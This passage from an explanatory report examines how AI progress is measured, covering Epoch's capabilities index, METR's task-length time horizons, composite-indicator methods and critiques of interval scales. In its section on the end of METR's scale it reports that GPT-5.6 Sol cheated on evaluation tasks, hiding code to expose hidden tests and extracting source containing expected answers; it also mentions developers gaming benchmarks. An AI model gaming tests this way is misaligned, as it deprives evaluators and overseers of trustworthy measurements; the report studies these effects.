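They also tested whether developers' attention to famous benchmarks inflates the index. They compared benchmarks from 2024 onwards that at least one large developer had reported with those that none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, or about a fifth of a year of progress. This is not good evidence for or against gaming, because random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a difference as large, and a comparison of only 19 benchmarks could easily have missed a modest effect. Epoch warns that developers of open-weight models,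 which anyone can download, may optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, in which case the index would understate their distance from the frontier.

### How the choice of curve sets the intervals

People mostly use the index to ask how fast AI is improving, so the size of the steps matters as well as the order of the models. To convert a score s into a distance from the benchmark's difficulty, the formula has to run backwards:

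C − D = (1/α) × ln(s / (1 − s))

With a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the two are 3 units apart. Equal gains in score correspond to different gains in capability, depending on the starting score.

| Change in score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in units (slope 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 88% | 61 | 2.99 |
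| 50% to 52% | 2 | 0.08 |
| 88% to 90% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 97% to 99% | 2 | 1.12 |

On the logistic curve, the step from 97% to 99% counts for 14 times as much as the step from 50% to 52%. This is reasonable if reducing errors by two thirds is a large achievement wherever it happens, but other curves would give different values. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which every two-point step counts the same. It explained 86.8% of the variation in the scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, so the data give no reason to prefer the logistic curve.

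The effect on a model's overall score is smaller than the table suggests. The original fit minimises errors in percentage points and typically misses by about ten, so moving from 97% to 99% on one of many benchmarks changes a model's estimated capability very little. The curve matters more where extreme scores link old and new tests. Only five models in Epoch's table have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS, and all of them scored at least 82% on the first and at most 7% on the second. If both tests had a slope of 1, GPT-4's scores of 92% and 1% would put their difficulties 7.0 units apart, while GPT-4o mini's scores of 91% and 7% would put them only 4.9 units apart. The fitted distance is a compromise between such values, and the slopes can also change, but it still depends on the ends of the curve, which the data describe worst.

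Epoch describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A scale with this property is called an interval scale. The claim holds only if the logistic curve is the right one for every benchmark. Chess ratings have a firmer basis, because a given difference in rating always corresponds to the same odds. By contrast, one unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but by 20 on one with a slope of 3. The order of the models is much more reliable than the distances between them, because any rising curve keeps a higher score above a lower one on the same test.

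### The frontier series and its break in 2024

Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* lists the models that set a new record on the index. The table shows some of them, with GPT-5 added at its fixed value.

| Model | Release | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
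| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The record score rose by 12.5 points in the ten months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, or about 15 points a year. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. Small differences in score mean little. For example, the ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so Claude Fable 5 may not be better than GPT-5.5 Pro.

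Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier rose by an average of 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units. They then looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines that meet at the best-fitting date, which was April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 after it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* likewise estimates that growth was about 90% faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year.

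The evidence for this acceleration is suggestive. The ratio of the two slopes was 1.95, just below the factor of 2 that Ho and colleagues required before counting an acceleration as detected. In simulated data with a moderate amount of noise, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the simulated pace was constant, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated, a positive result would raise that probability only to about 40%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag periods for further investigation.

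They attribute the change mainly to reasoning models, which reason at length before answering. A forecast that extended the trend from September 2024, just before these models spread, would have been slightly too low a year later. All the models that set records after September 2024 were reasoning models.

However, the tests changed at about the same time. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, only one appeared in 2023 and none in the first three months of 2024, but 22 appeared in April 2024 or later. Many of the new ones test coding, mathematics or long tasks on a computer, which reasoning models are good at. The formula gives each benchmark its own difficulty and slope, but it assumes that all of them share one shape of curve and measure one kind of capability. If the newer tests differ in either respect, part of the change in tests will appear as faster progress. These scores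 can't show how much of the break is real. A better check would be to run models from before and after April 2024 on one fixed set of tests that neither group had saturated.

The series also changes after publication, because Epoch refits all the models and benchmarks together whenever it adds data. In one edition, o3 scored 144.3 and Grok 4 scored 145.9, while in another they scored 146.8 and 147.4. GPT-5 stayed at about 150, so its lead over o3 shrank from more than five points to about three. o3 and GPT-5 came out four months apart, and an estimate of the pace of progress in mid-2025 based on those two models would have fallen by almost half. Forecasters who predict the ECI need to say which edition they will use to judge the prediction.

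Epoch's index leaves out models from before 2023. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* objected that extending the series back over older, saturated tests would have shown whether the method would still work when today's tests saturate. This is a practical concern now that scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 have risen to 97.6%. Unless someone keeps writing harder benchmarks, the index won't be able to distinguish between the best models, however good its statistics are.

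### Weighted averages

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on a chosen set of benchmarks. Readers can reproduce it with a calculator, and a model's score doesn't change when other models come out. But every model has to take every test, and a gain of two percentage points counts the same at 97% as at 50%. Treating those gains as equal is also an assumption about intervals, though a less visible one than the logistic curve.

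Averaging also doesn't connect scores on old tests with scores on new ones. When Artificial Analysis replaces a saturated or faulty benchmark, it issues a new version of the index, and a model's score can change even though the model has not. The company moved to version 4.3 in September 2026. Suppose a model averages 50% on nine tests and scores 80% on SWE-Bench Pro. With equal weights, its index is 53. If the company drops SWE-Bench Pro, the index falls to 50, and if it substitutes a harder test on which the model scores 10%, the index falls to 46. A chart that joins scores from different versions would therefore show rises and falls that don't reflect changes in the models, so the index is better for comparing models today than for measuring progress over several years.

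### A chained index of the whole field

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) handles a changing set of tests the way stock market indexes handle companies that enter and leave. Its Aggregate State of the Art (ASOTA) index combines the rates at which researchers break records on 8,858 task-dataset pairs from the website Papers With Code. The index does not rate individual models.

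For each day, the calculation finds the percentage by which each new record beats the old one. It then averages these percentages, giving more weight to tasks with more reported results. Finally, it multiplies the average by the number of records broken that day and divides by the number of task-dataset pairs added in the past year. Suppose two records fall on the same day, one by 2% on a task with 30 results and one by 6% on a task with 10. The weighted average is (30 × 2% + 10 × 6%) / 40, or 3%. If the database gained 200 pairs in the past year, the index rises by 3% × 2/200, or 0.03%. Compounding the daily changes gives the level of the index. Douglas and Verstyuk report its logarithm, scaled to equal 1 in 2009.

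A saturated test drops out without any adjustment because nobody breaks its record any more, and a new test enters when someone first beats its initial result. The series can therefore continue for as long as someone collects records. By this measure, AI performance doubled about every two and a half to three years, while the numbers of AI papers and patents, measured over a longer period, doubled every ten years.

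Such a doubling is hard to interpret because the index depends on how researchers report their scores. If accuracy on a task rises from 80% to 84%, the improvement counts as 5%. If they report the same result as a fall in the error rate from 20% to 16%, it counts as 20%. The last step of the calculation also makes the index depend on how many new pairs researchers add. If they had added 100 in the past year instead of 200, the same two records would have raised the index twice as much. Only 1,106 of the pairs have ten or more results, so most of the records belong to tasks that few people have tried. The ASOTA index is a reasonable measure of how busily the field is improving on its own tests, but it is of little use to a minister who wants to know what AI can do.

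### Normalisation, weights and compensation

Statisticians have long combined unlike quantities, for example to rank countries by competitiveness or quality of life. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (Nardo, Saisana and colleagues, 2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out the choices this involves. Three apply directly to AI benchmarks: how to put them on a common scale, how to weight them, and whether a high score on one may offset a low score on another.

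Normalisation puts the parts on a common scale. Benchmark scores can need it even though they are already percentages. If current models score between 88% and 92% on one test and between 20% and 60% on another, the second test determines almost the whole ranking in a plain average, although the two have equal weights. One remedy, min-max normalisation, gives the worst model 0 and the best 100 on each test. Both tests then affect the ranking equally, but the four points between 88% and 92%, which may be mostly noise, now count as much as the forty points on the other test. Each new record also changes the other models' scores. Dividing by the standard deviation, another common method, has similar effects. The ECI's curve also normalises scores, with the advantage that it accounts for how hard each test is.

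In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much of one quality makes up for a loss in another, which is not the same as how important each quality is. If coding has twice the weight of translation, a model that gains one point in coding can lose two in translation and still have the same score. People who assign weights by importance may not intend that trade-off.

An index can weight some benchmarks more than others even if nobody chose the weights. The ECI has no list of weights, but the number and kind of benchmarks it includes have the same effect. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two equally hard halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

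How much a high score on one benchmark can compensate for a low score on another depends on how the scores are combined. An arithmetic average allows full compensation. A geometric average, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, allows less, because a very low score pulls down the whole product.

| | Coding | Mathematics | Vision | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
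| Model X | 90 | 90 | 10 | 63 | 43 |
| Model Y | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Model X leads on the arithmetic average and Model Y on the geometric one. The geometric average is the better guide for a job that needs all three skills, but X is the better choice for a company that only wants software written. The ECI lets high scores offset low ones, because it estimates the single capability that best fits all of a model's scores. Epoch notes that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its field.

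The handbook recommends varying such choices to see whether the conclusions change. Ho and colleagues did this in part. When they dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a benchmark other than WinoGrande to fix the scale also made little difference. The average pace therefore does not depend on a few unusual tests. But every version drew on the same pool of benchmarks, so these checks cannot show how fast AI is progressing at kinds of work that the pool leaves out.

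The handbook also advises that readers should be able to break a composite into its parts. Epoch publishes the underlying scores and separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 155 points overall and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also gives ranges for these scores, which matter because a model can receive a domain score from as few as two benchmarks. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single capability with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. By its estimates, models have passed every group of people in scientific knowledge but human experts still lead in fluid intelligence, a difference that a single score would average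 out.

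## Task length as a single measure

METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can finish. It times skilled people on each task and uses their time as the measure of difficulty, whereas Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Even a reader who knows nothing about benchmarks can see that a model with a five-hour horizon is ahead of one with a five-minute horizon.

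### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), so one slow attempt has less effect than it would on an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

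METR then connects the model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it several times on every task. Each attempt passes or fails. The last step is to fit a curve for the chance of success, which METR (2026) gives in a study of its own modelling assumptions:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses. The formula is easier to use when written as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

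odds of success = (h / t)^β

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at 4-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 1/4, a factor of 16, while the tasks become 16 times longer, so β is 1. The 80% horizon is 15 minutes, and the 50% horizon is 60 minutes, where the odds are even. If β were 2 and the 50% horizon were still 60 minutes, the odds would fall faster as tasks got longer, and the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

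With only two task lengths, the curve goes exactly through both points. METR has tasks of many lengths, and one curve usually can't go through every point, so METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Similar tasks count for less. In a family of 16, each task has a quarter of the normal weight, so the family counts as four tasks.

METR fits each model separately because task difficulty is set in advance by how long humans take. A new release therefore doesn't change older models' horizons, though it can change their ECI scores when Epoch refits the index.

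### Why it became the best-known measure

The trend is as easy to grasp as the unit. The horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, so the models lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the horizon by the same amount. METR found that this exponential trend fitted much better than a linear one or a hyperbola, which curves up even faster. Unlike a benchmark score, which stops at 100%, the measure also has no ceiling in principle, because someone can always devise a longer task.

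Horizons stated in hours are easy to misread, though. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model works alone, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people METR times also don't know the project beforehand, much like new hires or freelancers, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do two hours of an experienced employee's work. On maintenance tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as hired contractors. If every task length were ten times too long for experienced staff, every horizon would be ten times too long as well, but the doubling time would stay the same.

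A bigger limitation is that the suite's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can mark. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at different levels, and expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An AI with a five-hour horizon in programming could therefore have a horizon of only a few minutes in another job. AI agents also did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

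Even within the suite, task length is an imperfect guide to difficulty. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the time people take determined how hard a task is for a model, GPT-5 would have succeeded about half the time on nearly all of these tasks. The horizon averages over large differences between tasks, much as a general factor does.

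The 80% horizon is closer to what an employer wants to know, and it is much shorter. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of almost 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes. METR reports that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the choice between them affects estimates of what a model can do now more than estimates of the pace of progress. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short. The formula for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but the curve is not very reliable that far from its middle.

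### How the results depend on METR's choices

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again. The table gives some of the 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Interval, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
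| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

Most of the changes are small compared with the uncertainty, but they steepen the trend because the estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on the old suite and 61-fold on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The estimated pace depends even more on where the trend line starts.

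| First year in the fit | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. It can be correctly quoted as saying that horizons double every three months or every six and a half months, depending on the time window. The shorter window is more relevant if the pace of progress changed in 2024, but it contains fewer models, so each one affects the result more.

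In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fit. It had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow, raising the 50% horizons of strong models and lowering those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.5's, for example, fell from 320 minutes to 293.

METR has few long tasks, so a strong model's 50% horizon depends partly on its results on short tasks. Failures on short tasks can make the fitted curve shallower and so raise the horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 60% of 4-hour tasks. Extending the curve to 50% gives a horizon of 12.6 hours. If the model improves to 94% on the 15-minute tasks and does no better on the 4-hour ones, the curve gets steeper and the horizon falls to 6.5 hours, about half as long, even though the model is better. METR saw a smaller effect in real data. When it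 counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when tasks with public text and solutions are excluded. Most of the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning problems on which it did far better than its predecessor, including one where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. *How to game the METR plot* had already pointed out that a developer could raise its horizon considerably by getting the longest tasks right, through luck or overfitting.

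The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest therefore probably include many whose lengths were overestimated by chance. Correcting for this could lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure how large the correction should be.

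Most of these adjustments stay within METR's wide confidence intervals, and they matter less for dating progress because the horizon is growing so fast. When it doubles every 89 days, an estimate that is 40% too high puts the trend only about six weeks ahead. The horizon's absolute level matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model can handle a full day's work.

### The end of the scale

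METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026 with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. None was longer than 30 hours. The measure has no theoretical ceiling, but extending it requires someone to write long tasks and pay skilled people to do them. One attempt at a 40-hour task takes a professional a working week, and METR needs several successful attempts for a good average.

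Cheating then made the next result almost impossible to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

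| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That is about four and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress at the fastest rate METR estimates. The upper end of the middle interval is 11,400 hours, which is between five and six years of full-time work.

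None of the treatments measures what the model could do without cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure, which is the usual rule, can make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve the task properly. It also means that a model's horizon can fall simply because it cheats more often. Counting the attempt as a success can make the horizon far too long. Leaving it out removes most of the evidence on long tasks, where evidence is scarcest. METR had no data for several of the informative long tasks once it excluded these attempts.

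METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR produces the best-known single indicator, yet it had to rely on other indicators when its own failed. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

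METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The suite now has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

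METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are hard to place on a scale of human time. Designing an evaluation may take a researcher a week, but the models seem to have failed more because of the kind of work than because of its length.

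Horizons also depend on how a model is allowed to work, so a reported horizon is incomplete without its test conditions, just as a benchmark score is incomplete without its harness. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tests Astra without letting it write out its reasoning and estimates that its 50% horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Part of the gap between minutes and a week has other causes, because the tasks differ from METR's and Astra comes close to saturating them.

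Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He says that data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI show much shorter horizons for real research work, and that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have if it had followed METR's trend. Work inside a company differs from METR's tasks in difficulty, context and how people judge success, so a difference in horizon length was to be expected. A lasting difference in growth rate would be more damaging, because the similar trends across domains are the main reason to expect METR's pace to hold elsewhere. However, four months is a short time in which to establish a lasting difference.

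### The same models on two graphs

METR's time horizons and the ECI rank the same models in much the same order, though their charts look different on linear axes. The horizons stay near zero for years and then rise steeply, while the ECI rises along two nearly straight lines that meet in 2024.

Ho and colleagues found a formula that converts one into the other. They fitted a line through about 60% of the models that had both measurements and used the rest as a check. With C for capability on their original scale, the horizon in minutes is approximately

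horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The table shows the results of applying this to five models, alongside METR's later measurements from January 2026, which used the new suite.

| Model | Capability C | Horizon from the formula | Horizon METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 101 minutes |
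| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |

The formula is off by more than a factor of two for Claude Opus 4, but it follows the general rise well. Because capability appears in the exponent, equal steps in capability multiply the horizon by equal factors. An increase of 0.19 units, or about 4.5 points on the published ECI, doubles the horizon. At the ECI's recent pace of 15 points a year, the formula implies a doubling about every 3.6 months, matching the figure reported in November. The straight line and the steep curve therefore show almost the same data on different vertical axes.

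The choice of axis can still reverse a conclusion about which advance was larger. In capability units, the step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.62) is larger than the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 (0.43). On METR's task-length measure, the second step is larger, at 154 minutes compared with about 57 for the first.

Measuring progress in hours can also make a slowdown look like an acceleration. Suppose the best model's horizon starts at one hour, and its ECI score rises by 10 points one year and 9 the next. By the same conversion, the horizon rises to 4.7 hours and then to 19. Progress slowed on the ECI, but the second year's gain in hours was almost four times the first. A journalist who saw only one of the charts could not notice the conflict.

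### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither graph can show which description is right. Saying that AI is speeding up or slowing down requires an interval scale, which has equal steps like those of a thermometer. According to Lewis, no existing measure provides such a scale for AI capability.

His argument separates two steps in interpreting a score. The reader first infers what the test measures, such as skill at answering mathematics questions, and then infers what they care about, such as being good at mathematics. Both steps can be imprecise and still support a ranking. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to say 50% better, because that requires an almost exact relationship at both steps. Running is one of the few cases with such a relationship, since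 a time over 100 metres is very nearly what people mean by speed. Chess ratings come close for a similar reason.

The ECI's intervals depend on giving every benchmark's curve the same shape. Lewis points out that if each curve could have its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models. If researchers selected only benchmarks with the same slope, one unit would always multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. That would be a real interval scale for the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, but equal gains in those odds need not be equal gains in capability.

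METR's measure looks stronger here because minutes have a true zero and two hours is twice as long as one. Lewis accepts that but doubts that capability is proportional to minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If minutes measured capability, the 426 minutes between these two successive versions would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the 80% horizon, the step is only about 40% as large as everything before it, so the comparison depends on the reliability level. But any quantity that doubles every six months will gain more in the latest seven months than in all its earlier history, so the oddity comes from exponential growth and would appear with other models too.

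Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in task length may reflect people more than AI. The time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Studies of human test-taking often find this pattern, and differences in ability tend to multiply people's times by a constant factor. If so, steady AI progress to harder tasks would appear as exponential growth in minutes. He also finds that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the plain percentage of METR's tasks a model completes, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points. A chart of that percentage looks much like the ECI's.

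Measuring task length in minutes has a reasonable defence. METR measured the human times independently, so the relationship between time and success is an empirical finding. Employers also pay for time, so if AI progress means that models can take over more paid work, doubling the length of a task may be close to doubling its value. Lewis finds this version more plausible but thinks the link is loose, and METR's own trials with software developers support him. Horizons rose several-fold, while the measured effect on productivity went only from a slowdown to a modest speedup.

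He also questions the acceleration that both graphs show in 2024. The ECI's new tests from that period favoured reasoning models. METR's suite combines very short single actions with longer projects, and the pace appears to change roughly where models move from one set to the other. Longer projects may separate models more sharply because they require many steps in a row. If a project needs ten successful steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the project 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the project 60% of the time. A gain of five percentage points on each step becomes a gain of 25 points on the whole project, so steady improvement would look faster once models reached the longer tasks. Lewis does not claim to have shown that this happened, but if it did, the agreement between the two graphs would be much weaker evidence of a real acceleration than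 it seems.

### What the correlation supports

A reader replied to Lewis that the ECI and METR's horizons correlate at 0.85, which suggests that both reflect something real. The correlation is higher, at about 0.92, because the 0.85 that Ho and colleagues report is an R², the share of variation that the fitted line explains. The line relates capability to the logarithm of the horizon, not to the horizon in minutes. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62, so the ECI's combined score predicts horizons better than a typical single benchmark does.

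This is good evidence that the measures rank models similarly, although models released years apart would fall in roughly the same order on almost any two tests. It does not establish how large the gaps between models are. It also can't show whether capability is proportional to the ECI, to minutes or to neither, since both measures could exaggerate the same gaps. Lewis notes that the ECI correlates at 0.97 with a plain ranking of the same models, but ranks are a poor measure of the speed of progress. If a developer released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one, the best model would climb a hundred places instead of one.

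Claims about the order of models are therefore the most secure. GPT-5 is ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is ahead of GPT-4, on both measures and by far more than the uncertainty. Some claims about the size of advances also hold. On any scale that keeps the order, the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 must be larger than the advance from o3 to GPT-5, because o3 lies between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Claims that are only about minutes hold too. METR can say, without defining capability, that the length of task models complete on its suite doubled in a given period.

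Whether AI progress as a whole is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. METR itself made a prominent claim of acceleration in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the figure was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi identifies this index as the ECI.

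That interval assumes that a point represents the same improvement anywhere on the index. If ten points near the top represented only as much improvement as five points lower down, a doubling of the measured pace would not be an acceleration. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR also had interviews and internal records, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check how far the conclusion holds without the index.

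## How a broad set of indicators is chosen and read

When cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon almost impossible to interpret, METR relied on whatever other evidence it had. Anyone who expects each indicator to fail at some point can choose substitutes beforehand. It is better to start from the events that matter and work back to the indicators likely to change before them. Collecting every published series is easier, but it tends to produce many charts that measure much the same thing.

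### From an event to a list

A labour minister who worries that AI will displace many office workers within two years can list the ways this might happen and look for a measurable sign of each.

| How office jobs could disappear | Indicator |
|---|---|
| AI agents become reliable enough to do whole jobs | Success rate on office tasks that take people a day or more |
| Employers reorganise work around tools that do parts of jobs | Share of firms using AI beyond a pilot project |
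| New companies with few staff undercut established ones | Revenue per employee at young firms |
| Employers stop replacing people who leave | Job advertisements for entry-level office work |

Each indicator has to move early enough to be useful. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports a talk on this problem by the economist Susan Athey at a 2019 workshop. Researchers who test an education programme may care about pupils' later earnings, but they can't wait ten years to measure them, so they need a short-term measure that predicts those earnings. Athey also warned that improving a short-term measure sometimes works against the long-term goal.

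The minister's four routes are alternatives. Any one of them could put many people out of work, so a sharp rise in one indicator is worrying even if the other three are flat, and an average of the four would hide it. Other events need several things to happen together. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid might require a model that can find software flaws, attackers with access to it and operators who have not fixed the flaws. The indicator that is furthest behind then matters most. People who draw up a list should say whether its items are alternatives or are all required, because the same mixed results can be alarming in the first case and reassuring in the second.

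The last step is to drop indicators that repeat others, which is what Dafoe's criterion of joint informativeness asks for.

### Measuring the overlap

Suppose n indicators all estimate the same quantity, with errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

indicators with unrelated errors. Ten indicators with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 10/7.3, or about 1.4 independent ones. A hundred are still worth only about 1.4, because the value can never exceed 1/r.

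Adding one indicator whose errors are unrelated to those of the original ten raises the set's value from 1.4 to 2.4, but only if the new indicator gets enough weight. The most accurate average gives it 42% of the weight and splits the rest among the other ten. A plain average of all eleven gives it only 9%, which raises the set's value to just 1.6 and loses most of the possible gain.

In this formula, r is the correlation between the indicators' errors, not their scores. Two accurate thermometers agree because both measure the same temperature, and benchmark scores can likewise be strongly correlated without the benchmarks sharing errors. Shared errors come from causes such as leaked answers or a common bias towards tasks that a computer can mark. Nobody knows the models' true capability, which would be needed to measure these errors, so any value of r for AI indicators is partly a judgement.

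If the indicators measure different things, it makes more sense to check how well the existing set predicts a new candidate. If the set explains 90% of the candidate's variation, the unexplained part has a standard deviation about a third as large as the original, which may not justify collecting another series. But past overlap is an imperfect guide to future overlap. Before 2004, analysts could learn little from clock speed that they could not learn from transistor counts. Then clock speed stalled while the counts kept rising. An indicator that duplicates another is worth keeping if it is easy to collect and the two could plausibly diverge.

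### What a long list costs

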